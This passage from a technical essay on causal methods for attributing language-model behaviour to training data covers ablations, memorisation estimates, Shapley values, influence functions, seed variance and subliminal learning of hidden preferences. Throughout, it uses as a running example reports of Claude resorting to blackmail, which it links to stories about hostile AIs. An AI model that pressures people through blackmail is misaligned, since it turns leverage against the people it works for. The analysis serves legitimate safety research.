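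*Learned, Then Lost* makes an even tighter comparison, but it still doesn't separate two properties of the data. Its runs replace a whole row of 1,024 tokens in one batch, so a run with the replacement differs from the unaltered run by much more than the 194-token passage of interest. To isolate the passage, the paper compares two altered runs whose rows differ only in those 194 tokens. One passage is about Jimmie Nicol, whose name appears four times elsewhere in the corpus, and the other is about the invented Gizmo Harrington. The passages have the same length and style, and they change the batch's gradient by amounts within 0.14% of each other. But the passage about Nicol is also true. The experiment was registered as a test of truth and reinterpreted, after the result was known, as a test of whether the corpus mentions the subject. The paper acknowledges that a single pair of passages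 can't distinguish the two.

| Change | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete documents | The remaining text | Length of the run, proportions of everything left |
| Replace with unrelated documents | Length of the run, other documents | Subject, style and vocabulary |
| Replace with similar documents | As above, and the general subject | Whatever the matching missed |
| Edit words | Most of each document | Frequencies of the edited words, coherence |

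The right comparison depends on the claim being tested, so the narrowest change to the data isn't always the best one. To test whether stories about hostile AIs contributed to Claude's blackmail, someone could rewrite each story so that the AI behaves well, keeping genre, length and subject nearly the same. The difference in blackmail would combine any harm from the hostile stories with any benefit from the rewritten ones, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that this benefit is considerable. The test would be good evidence that an AI's conduct in fiction matters, but it would probably overstate how much blackmail the original stories had caused. Replacing them with stories that have no AI would give a better estimate of that, although the comparison would be less tightly controlled.

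### Setting an exact count

The work discussed so far uses text that people wrote, in which nobody can count a property perfectly or vary it freely. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues avoided this problem by generating all their text from probabilistic automata. One automaton produces strings made entirely of a's, which are easy for transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to learn, and strings with an odd number of b's, which are hard for them to learn. A single setting controls how often each type appears. If a model does badly on odd-b strings when its corpus contains few of them, the cause might be their scarcity, the altered mix of string lengths, or the difficulty of the task itself.

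In their causal graph, set out earlier, the automaton confounds the link between the number of examples, N, and performance, M. The quantity of interest is the gap between the causal and correlational averages:

E[M | do(N)] − E[M | N]

The left-hand term is the difficult one because it requires a corpus with exactly N occurrences from every automaton. One could generate corpora and discard those with the wrong count, but the probability of getting exactly N shrinks exponentially as N moves away from the automaton's natural average.

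Their sampler avoids the waste by deciding the counts before the strings. Let z(n) be the probability that one string contains the task n times, and z_K(N) the probability that K strings contain it N times in total. The sampler gives the opening string n occurrences with probability

z(n) · z_{K−1}(N − n) / z_K(N)

and repeats this for each later string with whatever remains of N. Take an invented case with two strings, where each string contains the task zero times with probability 0.5, once with probability 0.3 and twice with probability 0.2. Two occurrences in total can arise as 0 and 2 (0.10), 1 and 1 (0.09), or 2 and 0 (0.10), so z₂(2) is 0.29. The opening string gets no occurrences about 34% of the time, one about 31%, and two about 34%. The sampler then builds each string symbol by symbol, weighting every possible step by the chance that the rest of the string will contain exactly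 the number still due. To compute those chances, the method replaces each probability in the automaton with a list of probabilities, one for each possible count. The authors call the arithmetic for combining such lists the binning semiring. In practice it was about a hundred times faster than discarding corpora.

The reversed trend mentioned earlier appeared in the largest experiment, which used 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols and applied the exact counts to 97 of them. Performance was measured as the divergence between the model's predictions and the automaton's true probabilities for the targeted symbol, so lower is better. With exact counts, divergence fell as the symbol became more frequent. In the freely generated corpora, it rose until the symbol had appeared about 250 times, then fell. Automata that naturally produce few occurrences happen to be easier to learn, so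 someone who had only the correlational curve would wrongly conclude that, up to a point, more examples make a model worse.

Random variation in the machines' layout caused only part of this confounding. With one fixed layout of 40 states and varying probabilities, the causal and correlational estimates still differed at most of the states examined. At low counts, they differed by a factor of about ten or more at three of these states.

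Setting an exact count is about as clean as a data intervention gets, but it still changes other properties of the corpus. Each corpus in the exact-count experiments contains 500 strings. If 400 of them must have an odd number of b's, at most 100 can consist entirely of a's, and the mix of lengths changes too. The method removes the confounder by breaking the link between the count and the choice of automaton, but the count is still linked to the other contents of the corpus. The method therefore estimates the combined effect of more examples and everything that normally accompanies them in a corpus from the same automaton.

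The graph also omits an arrow from the automaton to the trained model. To make training more efficient, the team trained each model on the automaton's true probabilities for the next symbol, so the automaton affects the model directly as well as through the sampled strings, unless one counts those probabilities as part of the dataset. Adding the arrow would not change the calculation, which already averages over automata in their original proportions.

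Snæbjarnarson and colleagues note that natural language would need approximate labels instead of exact counts. Joint mentions of Dante and Florence are one such label, and the hand-checked documents from C4 indicate how approximate it can be.

### Estimating memorisation without retraining

For one behaviour, memorisation, researchers can avoid the problem of filler by not changing the data. Memorisation, in the causal sense, is how much training on a text changes a model's ability to predict it. The obvious way to measure this is to compare retrained models. *TRAP* (2026) defines the estimand as the average log-probability of a text under models that trained on it, minus the average under models that did not. Both groups otherwise train on the same kind of data, so the subtraction cancels out whatever a model would learn about the text from other documents.

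Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, object that an average over many training runs describes an architecture and not any particular model. Their estimand concerns one run:

τ(g, c) = E[Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞) | G(x) = g]

Here x is a piece of text, G(x) is the step at which the model trained on it, and Y_c is the log-probability the model assigns to x at a later checkpoint c. The symbol ∞ means that the model never trained on x, so the second term is unobservable.

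They estimate memorisation with difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. It takes the change in the trained text's log-probability from just before step g to checkpoint c, and subtracts the change over the same period for text the model never trained on. Suppose the average for a batch rises from −100 to −90, while the average for held-out text rises from −102 to −95. The batch improved by 10 and the held-out text by 7, so the estimate is 3. Comparing only the final averages would give 5, because the batch was already 2 points easier to predict at the start.

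The method rests on two assumptions:

- **Parallel trends.** Without training on the batch, the model's predictions of it would have improved, on average, by as much as its predictions of the held-out text.
- **No anticipation.** Training on a batch has no effect before it happens.

The simple comparison at the end requires the stronger assumption that the batch and the held-out text come from the same distribution. Parallel trends can hold even if one is harder than the other, for instance because developers removed duplicates from only one. Parallel trends are plausible when developers shuffle the corpus, but not when they save a particular kind of text for late in training. If a batch of code arrives amid other code, the model would improve faster on it than on a mixed held-out set even without training on that batch, and the estimate would count the difference as memorisation.

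Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same shuffled corpus. They evaluated saved checkpoints on a sample of 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. Text from the end of the pass through the corpus remained the most strongly memorised. The pattern across steps in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model, which would make it possible to forecast memorisation with little compute, at least within this family.

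The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the team treated all the text between two of them as if the model had read it at once. An effect that fades within a few hundred steps would be partly gone before the nearest measurement. *Learned, Then Lost* suggests this could matter. Fifty steps after the study's passages entered training, the models that had seen a passage predicted it better in all eight pairs of runs, but by the final step there was no detectable difference.

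Difference-in-differences works here because every piece of text has its own outcome, so text the model never trained on can stand in for the missing counterfactual. The experiments on OLMo 2 have a similar structure, with targeted facts in place of trained text and control items in place of held-out text. Blackmail lacks this structure because a model has only one blackmail rate. Every document in the corpus may have contributed to that rate, and the same model has no second blackmail rate, unaffected by training, to subtract from it.

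## Whether training examples act independently

Dividing a model's blackmail rate among the documents in its training corpus requires an assumption about how their effects combine. The usual assumption is that documents act independently, so their effects add up.

This resembles causal inference's assumption of **no interference**, under which one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. If z₁, …, zₙ are the treatments that n people receive and Yᵢ is the outcome of person i, it states that

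Yᵢ(z₁, …, zₙ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

Vaccination breaks this assumption, because an unvaccinated child is less likely to catch measles when the rest of the class has had the vaccine. Training documents all affect the same model, so they are more like several drugs that one patient takes together. Write S for the set of documents (or groups of documents) in the training data and v(S) for the behaviour measure after training on them. If they act independently, then

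v(S) = b + Σ aᵢ

where the sum runs over the members of S, b is the behaviour measure without any of them, and aᵢ is the fixed contribution of document i.

Researchers assume that contributions are additive when they sum attribution scores, for example to estimate how much of a behaviour a genre accounts for or to predict the effect of removing that genre. A score for a single document doesn't need this assumption. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* that a predictor that adds up fixed scores gives each document the same contribution whatever else is in the data. This applies to influence functions, TracIn and MAGIC, however accurate the individual scores are.

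Additivity can still be a good approximation. MAGIC predicted the results of retraining very well when a random 1% of the data was removed. But random examples are seldom closely related, whereas attribution claims are usually about a genre or a source, whose documents resemble each other.

### Duplicates and joint needs

Suppose a training set contains two groups of documents, and either is enough to teach the model a particular behaviour. Removing one group changes nothing because the other is still there, but removing both eliminates the behaviour. A team that tested the groups one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

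In the reverse case, the behaviour appears only if the model trains on both groups. For example, the test might ask for a poet's country of birth, when one group gives the town where the poet was born and the other gives the country that town is in. Removing either group eliminates the behaviour, so each seems responsible for all of it, and the two shares add up to 200%.

| | Either suffices | Both needed | Effects add |
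|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with neither group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With A only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| With B only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| With both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop when A is left out | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The **Shapley value**, from game theory, is a group's average contribution over every order in which the groups could be added. If either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour, A contributes 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes after B. If both are needed, these contributions are reversed, so A's Shapley value is a half in either case. The values of all the groups add up to the difference between training on everything and training on nothing, which makes them a sensible way to divide credit or payment. They are a poor guide to what to remove, because A has the same value in both cases even though removing it eliminates the behaviour when both groups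 are needed and has no effect when either is enough.

With more groups, Shapley values can fail to predict which combinations produce the behaviour. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups, where the behaviour needs at least one of groups 1 and 2, and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, every group has a Shapley value of a quarter, so the values of any two groups add up to a half. But four of the six possible pairs produce the behaviour and the other two don't.

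The three columns of the table share a causal graph, so anyone who draws it must also state how the effects combine. Anthropic's account of the blackmail resembles the case where both causes are needed, since it involves hostile stories and a gap in safety training. If that is right, either removing the stories or closing the gap would have prevented much of the blackmail, and calling the stories "the original source" gives only half of the explanation.

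Before most of this work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) reported outputs that no single source explains. Dai and Gifford built image generators by averaging the predictions of many separately trained models. They trained a different combination of the models on each data source's images, so they could remove a source's influence without retraining by switching off the models that had trained on it. One generator had 20 models and produced handwritten digits in pure black and white, from training images divided among 190 sources. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever source was removed. In generators with continuous colours, images are unlikely to stay exactly the same, but the largest change from removing any one source shrank as the training set grew.

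Dai and Gifford call images that can still be generated after any one source is removed "unattributable". They suggest that these images might escape existing copyright standards, because generating them doesn't require access to any particular work. That inference is premature, because they did not remove several sources together. An image might still depend entirely on two sources that had copied the same drawing.

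### A correction for pairs of examples

The influence function estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. This can go wrong in two ways. The movements of the weights may not add up, and the behaviour may not change in proportion to the movement. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the latter error. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇Lᵢ, so that uᵢ/n is the estimated movement of the weights when example i is removed, and let u be the sum of uᵢ over the group. Their estimate is

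change in B ≈ (1/n) ∇Bᵀu + (1/2n²) uᵀH_B u

where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of the behaviour measure. The left-hand term is the usual sum of scores. The other expands into a contribution uᵢᵀH_B uⱼ for every pair of examples, including each example paired with itself.

The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 illustrates the effect of the extra term. The ordinary influence function gave zero for every removal when the behaviour measure was the squared error of their mean on a test value of 4.

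| Numbers removed | Exact rise in error | Influence function | With pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.78 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.36 |

The numbers 1 and 2 both pull the mean down, so removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the two separate removals. The numbers 1 and 10 pull in opposite directions, so the effects of removing them partly cancel. The corrected estimates reproduce both patterns, but they are all too small because the formula still adds up the changes in the weights and underestimates each one. They also wrongly rank removing 10 above removing 1 and 2.

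Heo and colleagues show that for logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, when the behaviour measure is a loss, the pairwise contribution is positive for similar examples with the same label and negative for similar examples with different labels. For example, two pictures of the same kind of shoe are largely redundant, while pictures of a shoe and a similar-looking boot complement each other because together they indicate where the boundary between the classes lies.

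The team tested the formula on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression on handwritten digits; a small neural network on the same digits, pictures of clothing and two numerical datasets; and a deeper network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each group, usually of 400 examples, contained a random example and those on which the model's output was most similar. The team retrained the model from scratch without the group and measured the change in test loss. In all six cases, the corrected estimate had a higher rank correlation with the real changes than the ordinary influence function did, by as much as 0.67. The ordinary estimate did well on the digits, but its correlation was close to zero in the harder cases. An older correction, which addresses the movement of the weights instead, gave unstable results.

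The examples in each group were chosen to be similar. Adding scores works worst for such groups, so the improvement would probably be smaller for random ones. Groups of similar examples are still the relevant test for a claim about a genre. But a rank correlation shows only that the formula orders groups better. Supporting a claim that certain documents account for half of a behaviour also requires knowing the size of the effect.

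Assuming additivity can also make data selection worse. Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting the examples with the best individual influence scores gave an average of 57.3 over seven tests, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. Adding the pairwise term, which penalizes a candidate for resembling examples already selected, raised the average to 66.9. Both influence-based methods used the same gradients, so the difference between them comes from the interactions. In a smaller experiment on digits, selecting by individual scores favoured a few classes and neglected the rest.

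The formula is least likely to help with exact duplicates. If a model has learned a fact perfectly from two identical documents, the gradients, the estimated movements and the pairwise term will in practice all be almost zero, even though the model would lose the fact if both were removed from the training data.

### Training on every combination

When there are only a few groups of data, researchers can avoid approximations by training a model on every combination. Heidari and colleagues did this with eight groups, which make 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Three of the groups, A, B and C, each taught a different relation among eleven entities. A fourth was a replica of A, and the other four were distractors. The model was only a set of probability tables, one per relation, so each run was very short. They measured behaviour as the log-probability of the right answer after applying the relations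 from A, B and C in turn. They trained the model on all 256 combinations from each of three random starting points, which gives exact Shapley values for each starting point.

An idealized version, in which the answer is simply right or wrong, shows how a replica affects the values. Write each group's letter as 1 if it is in the data and 0 if not, with A′ for the replica. Then

v = (A + A′ − AA′)BC = ABC + A′BC − AA′BC

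The Shapley value divides each product equally among its members. Group A and its replica therefore get 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 each, while B and C get 5/12 each. Without the replica, A, B and C would each get 1/3. Copying A halves the total credit for its relation, from 1/3 to 1/6, although that relation is just as necessary for the answer. A Shapley value for a genre of stories would likewise depend on how many other sources taught the same thing.

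The purpose of the experiment was to see whether a fitted model could recover such effects from only some of the combinations. This matters because the number of combinations doubles with every group, and 20 groups would already require more than a million runs. A **tensor network datamodel**, in its simplest form, predicts

v(S) ≈ Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ)

where zⱼ is 1 if group j is in the data and 0 otherwise, and the α's and β's are numbers fitted to the completed runs. A single product can express a need for all eight groups at once with just 16 numbers, whereas a sum of separate contributions can't express it at all. With 64 of the 256 outcomes, this model had the lowest average error of the methods compared, both for Shapley values and for interactions among two or three groups. With 32 outcomes it did about as well as simpler regressions.

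In a larger experiment with 24 groups, a small language-model-style network was trained from scratch on each sampled combination. Each test question needed two particular relations, each taught by three interchangeable groups. The table gives prediction error as a fraction of outcome variance. The tensor model used here links the groups in a chain.

| Training runs observed | Additive model | Tensor model |
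|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 512 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

Quadrupling the number of runs barely improved the additive model, because its error came from assuming that the effects of training examples add up.

Heidari and colleagues designed that task to contain strong interactions, so it doesn't show how common they are. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on different mixtures of documents about sport and music, the additive model explained 58% of the variance in new outcomes, and a single tensor model explained 67%. On a news-classification task, simpler models with interactions gave more accurate attributions overall.

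Whether two groups are redundant can also depend on when training stops. In another experiment, Heidari and colleagues took arithmetic expressions with two, three, four or five operators and randomly split the examples of each length in half. They again trained models on all 256 combinations of the eight resulting groups. On test problems with five operators, the two halves of the five-operator data reinforced each other around the time the models learned the task. By the end of training they were redundant, and adding both raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points less than the sum of their separate gains. This is probably because neither half was enough on its own at first, but either was nearly enough by the end. Departures from additivity accounted for up to about 66% of the variance between combinations during training, and 22% at the end.

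### When the model collects its own data

So far, removing one document has left the other documents unchanged. In reinforcement learning, changing one example can change which examples come later, so the causal graph needs separate nodes for each round:

model₁ → data₁ → model₂ → data₂ → model₃

An arrow also runs from each model to the next. A change to data₁ can affect model₃ by altering model₂, which is then trained on the same later data, or by altering what data₂ contains.

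*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* separates two counterfactuals that are identical when the dataset is fixed. **Replay** changes the weight of one example and trains the altered model on exactly the data that the original model collected. **Conditional intervention** keeps everything fixed up to and including that example, then lets the altered model collect new data. Let h be the history up to that point, c a possible sequence of later data, and 1 + ε the weight of the example, so that ε = −1 means that the model saw the example but did not learn from it. The expected final behaviour is

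Ψ(ε) = Σ_c Q_ε(c | h) · F(θ_ε(h, c))

Q_ε is the probability that the altered model would collect c, θ_ε is the final model, and F measures its behaviour. The quantity to estimate is Ψ(ε) − Ψ(0). Replay uses the original probabilities Q₀ throughout, so it omits the example's effect on later data.

The two can even have opposite signs. Suppose a learner chooses between two options, one that always pays a reward and one that pays 95% of the time. It starts with a 25% probability of choosing the better option, chooses it, receives a reward, and raises the probability to 50%. The next and last round uses a large step size of 2, so a reward will move the probability to 98% if the learner chooses the better option and to 2% if it chooses the other.

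Suppose the first reward had counted for slightly more. For each unit of extra weight, the formulas in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* give a replay effect of −0.012 and an interventional effect of +0.246 on the final probability of choosing the better option. The replay effect is negative because the update rule takes smaller steps towards an option the learner already favours. The extra weight also strengthens the learner's preference for the better option, which makes it more likely to choose that option in the next round and finish at 98%. Replay leaves out this much larger benefit.

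Collecting more replay results doesn't solve the problem. The paper proves that two environments can have the same probability for every later sequence under the original model, and the same replay result for each sequence, but different interventional effects. This is possible because these data don't show how the probabilities would change if the model changed. The error is small when the learning rate is low and the model keeps a reasonable chance of making each choice.

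The interventional effect is identified, meaning that enough runs of the original process would determine it, if the model influences later data only through its own choices. Each round must then factor into three parts:

P(situation | history) × π(choice | situation) × P(reward | situation, choice, history)

Only the middle part may depend on the model. The researcher must also know the training rule, the model's probability for each choice, and how to compute F. Finally, there must be overlap, which means that the original model had some chance of producing any sequence the altered one could. Since the outer parts are the same for both models, they cancel, and the researcher can reweight each original run by

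Λ = Π π_ε(choice | situation) / π₀(choice | situation)

and average Λ times the final behaviour. If the altered model would make a choice with probability 0.3 where the original had 0.2, that choice multiplies the weight of the run by 1.5.

Reinforcement learning on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed scorer roughly fits these conditions. But a developer usually has only one run, and a product of thousands of ratios can easily become enormous or almost zero, so an effect that is identified in principle may be impossible to estimate well. If the model's state also affects which prompts arrive or how the scorer works in an unknown way, even unlimited runs of the original process do not determine the effect.

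The goblin case probably doesn't meet these conditions, because the model's answers are suspected to have fed into later training data. To work out from its logs how many goblins the reward caused, the company would need to know which answers its staff and filters would have selected from a model trained without that reward.

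## Hyperparameters, random seeds and model scale

The arithmetic experiment by Heidari and colleagues showed that how much a group of data contributes can depend on when training stops. The learning rate, the random seed and the size of the model can also change what a dataset does. The third premise of an attribution claim is that the data's effect would survive changes in all of these, and even a well-run ablation cannot test this on its own.

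### Fixed or retuned settings

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, describe a common division of labour at AI companies. A data team compares candidate corpora by training small models on them with identical settings. A training team then takes the winning corpus and tunes the large model's settings to suit it. This tuning adds an arrow from the dataset to the settings:

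dataset → weights → behaviour measure

dataset → training settings → weights

The settings are then a mediator. Write Y(D, λ) for the behaviour measure after training on dataset D with settings λ, and λ(D) for the settings the developer would choose for D. If an ablation changes D to D′ and keeps the settings at λ₀, it estimates a direct effect:

Y(D′, λ₀) − Y(D, λ₀)

If the developer retunes for each dataset, the comparison estimates the total effect:

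Y(D′, λ(D′)) − Y(D, λ(D))

Both are legitimate estimands, but they are incomplete until the settings or the tuning procedure is specified. The direct effect may differ for every λ₀. The total effect depends on what the developer tunes for, which is usually validation loss (the loss on text held out from training). Retuning after removing some stories could therefore raise or lower a model's blackmail rate as a side effect. The two effects nearly coincide if the stories are a tiny part of the corpus, because nobody would retune, but they might diverge if the stories make up a tenth of it.

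Wang and colleagues show that the sign of a direct effect can depend on the learning rate. They trained GPT2-Small, a 125-million-parameter model, on the web corpus DCLM and on a variant with a stricter filter against repetitive documents. At the lower of two similar learning rates, DCLM gave better validation loss and better average scores on five benchmarks. The ranking reversed at the slightly higher rate. Both rates were ordinary choices, and the team repeated the runs with three seeds.

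A single training step is enough to show how this can happen. For a step of size η, the change in validation loss is approximately

change in loss = −ηg + (η²/2)h

The term g is the product of the training and validation gradients, which measures how well the step points towards lower validation loss. The curvature term h measures how quickly the benefit runs out as the step gets longer. For example, two invented datasets might have g = 1 and h = 8 (dataset A), and g = 0.8 and h = 2 (dataset B).

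| Learning rate | Change with A | Change with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.0400 | −0.0375 | A |
| 0.10 | −0.0600 | −0.0700 | B |
| Best for each dataset | −0.0625 (η = 0.125) | −0.1600 (η = 0.4) | B |

A points in the better direction, but larger steps in that direction overshoot. The ranking changes at η = 2(1 − 0.8)/(8 − 2), or about 0.067. The rows with a shared learning rate show direct effects, and the bottom row shows the total effect. Attribution by gradient similarity uses only g, so it ranks A first at every learning rate.

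Wang and colleagues recommend a tiny learning rate for the small models used to compare data recipes. They tested this on 23 recipes: ten mixtures of sources from the Pile corpus, three established web corpora, six quality filters and four levels of filtering for repetition. For each recipe, they tuned the large model over a grid of learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights). GPT2-Small trained at a standard learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ ranked the recipes very differently from the tuned one-billion-parameter Pythia-1B. With a tiny rate, the rank correlation exceeded 0.95. (The paper's text gives that rate as 10⁻⁵, but a figure caption gives 10⁻⁶.) With GPT2-Large as the target, switching from the standard rate to the tiny one raised the correlation from below 0.75 to above 0.92. Choosing a corpus using small models trained at the standard rate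 could raise the target's validation loss by more than 0.25.

The one-step formula doesn't explain these results, since in the table A wins at a tiny learning rate but B wins after tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that g measures how similar the training data are to the validation data, and that this similarity also limits the best loss a dataset can achieve. Some evidence for this comes from adding up g over the first 2,000 steps of GPT2-Small's training. The total had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the performance of the tuned large models, even at learning rates where the small model's own loss had a correlation below 0.4. This total closely resembles a TracIn score for a whole corpus, so an attribution score can predict the result of large-scale training better than the loss of a badly configured small run does.

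They also prove a theorem, but only for two-layer random-feature models. In these networks the first layer keeps its random initial weights and training adjusts only the output layer. The theorem takes two datasets without label noise whose best achievable validation losses differ. It states that the dataset with the lower expected loss in a small-rate run also has the lower best achievable loss, provided that the network is wide enough, training lasts long enough, and

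c₀/T ≤ η ≤ min(αBm, η_max)

where T is the number of steps, B the batch size, m the width of the network, and the other symbols are constants. The lower limit is easy to overlook. A tiny learning rate is acceptable only if T is large enough for the network to come close to finishing its training. The language-model experiments were probably not in that regime, since Wang and colleagues say that such rates converge too slowly for training a complete model. The theorem therefore makes their advice more plausible without explaining why it worked for GPT2-Small.

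The experiments also have limits as evidence for attribution. All the models trained on each text once, and none had more than about a billion parameters. The outcomes were validation loss and a few benchmarks, and a rank correlation between whole corpora does not show how much a particular group of documents contributed. A tiny learning rate would also be a poor choice for studying misconduct such as blackmail, which a model that has barely learned to write cannot carry out.

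### Random seeds and the spread of outcomes

Two runs with the same data and settings still differ, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of outcomes over runs that include the example and the distribution over runs that don't. This difference can be a change in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of results would have to move to match the other.

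Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains many models on a corpus containing stories about hostile AIs. Half of the models never blackmail, and the other half blackmail in 40% of tests. Without the stories, every model blackmails in 20% of tests. The stories don't change the mean blackmail rate, but they raise the standard deviation across models from 0 to 20 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of blackmail rates is also 20 points. A company that trained only one model on each corpus would conclude that the stories either added 20 points or removed 20. Since developers usually release one model from one large run, a change in the spread matters to them even when the mean stays the same.

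Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, in small models, removing some training examples mainly changes how much predictions vary between runs. In a one-dimensional regression, the point whose removal shifted the mean prediction most was different from one whose removal shifted it modestly but made predictions vary much more. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, they used influence functions to pick training images whose removal should change the variance but barely affect the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction. Nobody has yet shown how common such examples are in the training of large language models.

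Influence functions can make such predictions because they also describe how a distribution of trained models moves. Suppose that repeated training produces weights θ with a probability proportional to exp(−βJ(θ)), where J is the average training loss and a large β means that runs end close to a minimum. This is called a Boltzmann distribution. Reducing the weight of example k by ε changes J to J − εLₖ. For a model with a single weight and a minimum at θ*, J is approximately a constant plus ½H(θ − θ*)², and Lₖ is approximately a constant plus s(θ − θ*), where H is the curvature and s is the slope of Lₖ. Completing the square gives

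½H(θ − θ*)² − εs(θ − θ*) = ½H(θ − θ* − εs/H)² + constant

The distribution of trained models keeps its shape, and its centre moves by εs/H. With many weights, this shift is εH⁻¹∇Lₖ, which is the influence function. If different runs end at different minima, each minimum has its own shift, and the spread of behaviour can grow or shrink. To predict the new distribution, one trains several models, calculates the shift for each, and measures how the shifted models behave.

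The proof assumes that Lₖ has the same value at all the best minima. If it doesn't, removing the example could change how often runs end at each minimum. The formula would miss this change because it only moves models within the minimum they have already reached. For example, it would miss the effect of hostile stories that made runs more likely to end at a minimum where the model blackmails. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also refine the earlier argument from unrolled differentiation. In their version, the effect of an example converges to the influence function plus a term that lies along flat directions of the loss and depends on the history of the run. In a small regression network, the predictions of unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

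Random variation also makes leave-one-out experiments expensive. If the results of repeated runs have standard deviation σ, comparing the averages of n runs on each dataset gives a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a real effect δ to be twice its standard error takes

n = 8σ²/δ²

runs per dataset. With σ at 3 percentage points, an effect of 6 points needs two runs on each dataset and an effect of 1 point needs 72. If one document changes the behaviour by a thousandth of a point, the number is 72 million. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue on these grounds that leave-one-out is "just noisy", and that a poor match with a few retrained models doesn't show that influence functions get the distribution wrong. This explanation can be true alongside the one that Bae and colleagues gave, that the formula approximates something other than retraining.

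Researchers also have to decide which random choices to repeat, including the generation of any synthetic training data. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the seed used to generate their data mattered much more than the seed used for training. A team that trains ten models on one set of generated stories may therefore still know little about the effect of similar stories. Checking that the seeds differ is also useful. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that some published models, supposedly trained from different initial weights, had started from the same ones, so the researchers had to train replacements.

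Hardware adds variation even when every seed is fixed, as the repeated OLMo 2 runs showed. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about an open-weight language model, describes two precautions. The company fixes the order of its pretraining data in a file before a run starts, and it enforces determinism in the ablations for a later stage, so that it can trace sudden jumps in the loss to particular batches.

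### The starting model as an effect modifier

The same dataset can have different effects on different models. The clearest demonstrations come from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. As Nief and colleagues describe the procedure, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student may start naming the cat as its favourite animal. Because the fine-tuning data contains no documents about cats, an ablation that removed such documents would leave the data unchanged.

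According to Tang and colleagues' summary of the original explanation, if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a training step on the teacher's output moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher's change. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. In causal terms, the starting model is an effect modifier, because training on the teacher's numbers causes a preference for cats in one model and has no visible effect on another.

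Some later experiments also found little or no transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions, with three animals. Qwen students trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before training. When Qwen was the teacher and OLMo the student, the rate for dogs rose slightly, from 11.9% to 13.2%, while the rate for tigers fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the result from preferences to a skill. A Qwen teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated instructions. Training on those answers made a student with the same starting weights better at counting letters, but a student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

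Tang and colleagues then showed that the modifier is a matter of degree. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated under many combinations of settings, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. Unless noted otherwise, the results in the table are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. A student counts as affected if it assigns the animal a higher probability than every control.

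| Relation between teacher and student | Students affected | Median gain among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

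Statistical tests showed more affected students in every row than chance would produce, so transfer does not require shared initial weights, though sharing them makes a large difference. The median gains overstate the typical effect because they exclude students that showed no clear effect. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. These results are compatible with the failures to find transfer between Qwen and OLMo, because an effect can exist for some combination of models and settings and still be undetectable in an ordinary experiment.

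The modifier has two parts. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different points in Pythia's pretraining and found that

transfer ≈ teacher factor × student factor

With a correction for how close together the two checkpoints were, this explained 90% to 97% of the variation in held-out pairs. Some checkpoints worked well as teachers but poorly as students. For example, numbers generated by one early checkpoint of Pythia-160M had little effect on that checkpoint but a larger effect on later ones. A researcher who tested the numbers only on the checkpoint that generated them would have underestimated their effect on later checkpoints.

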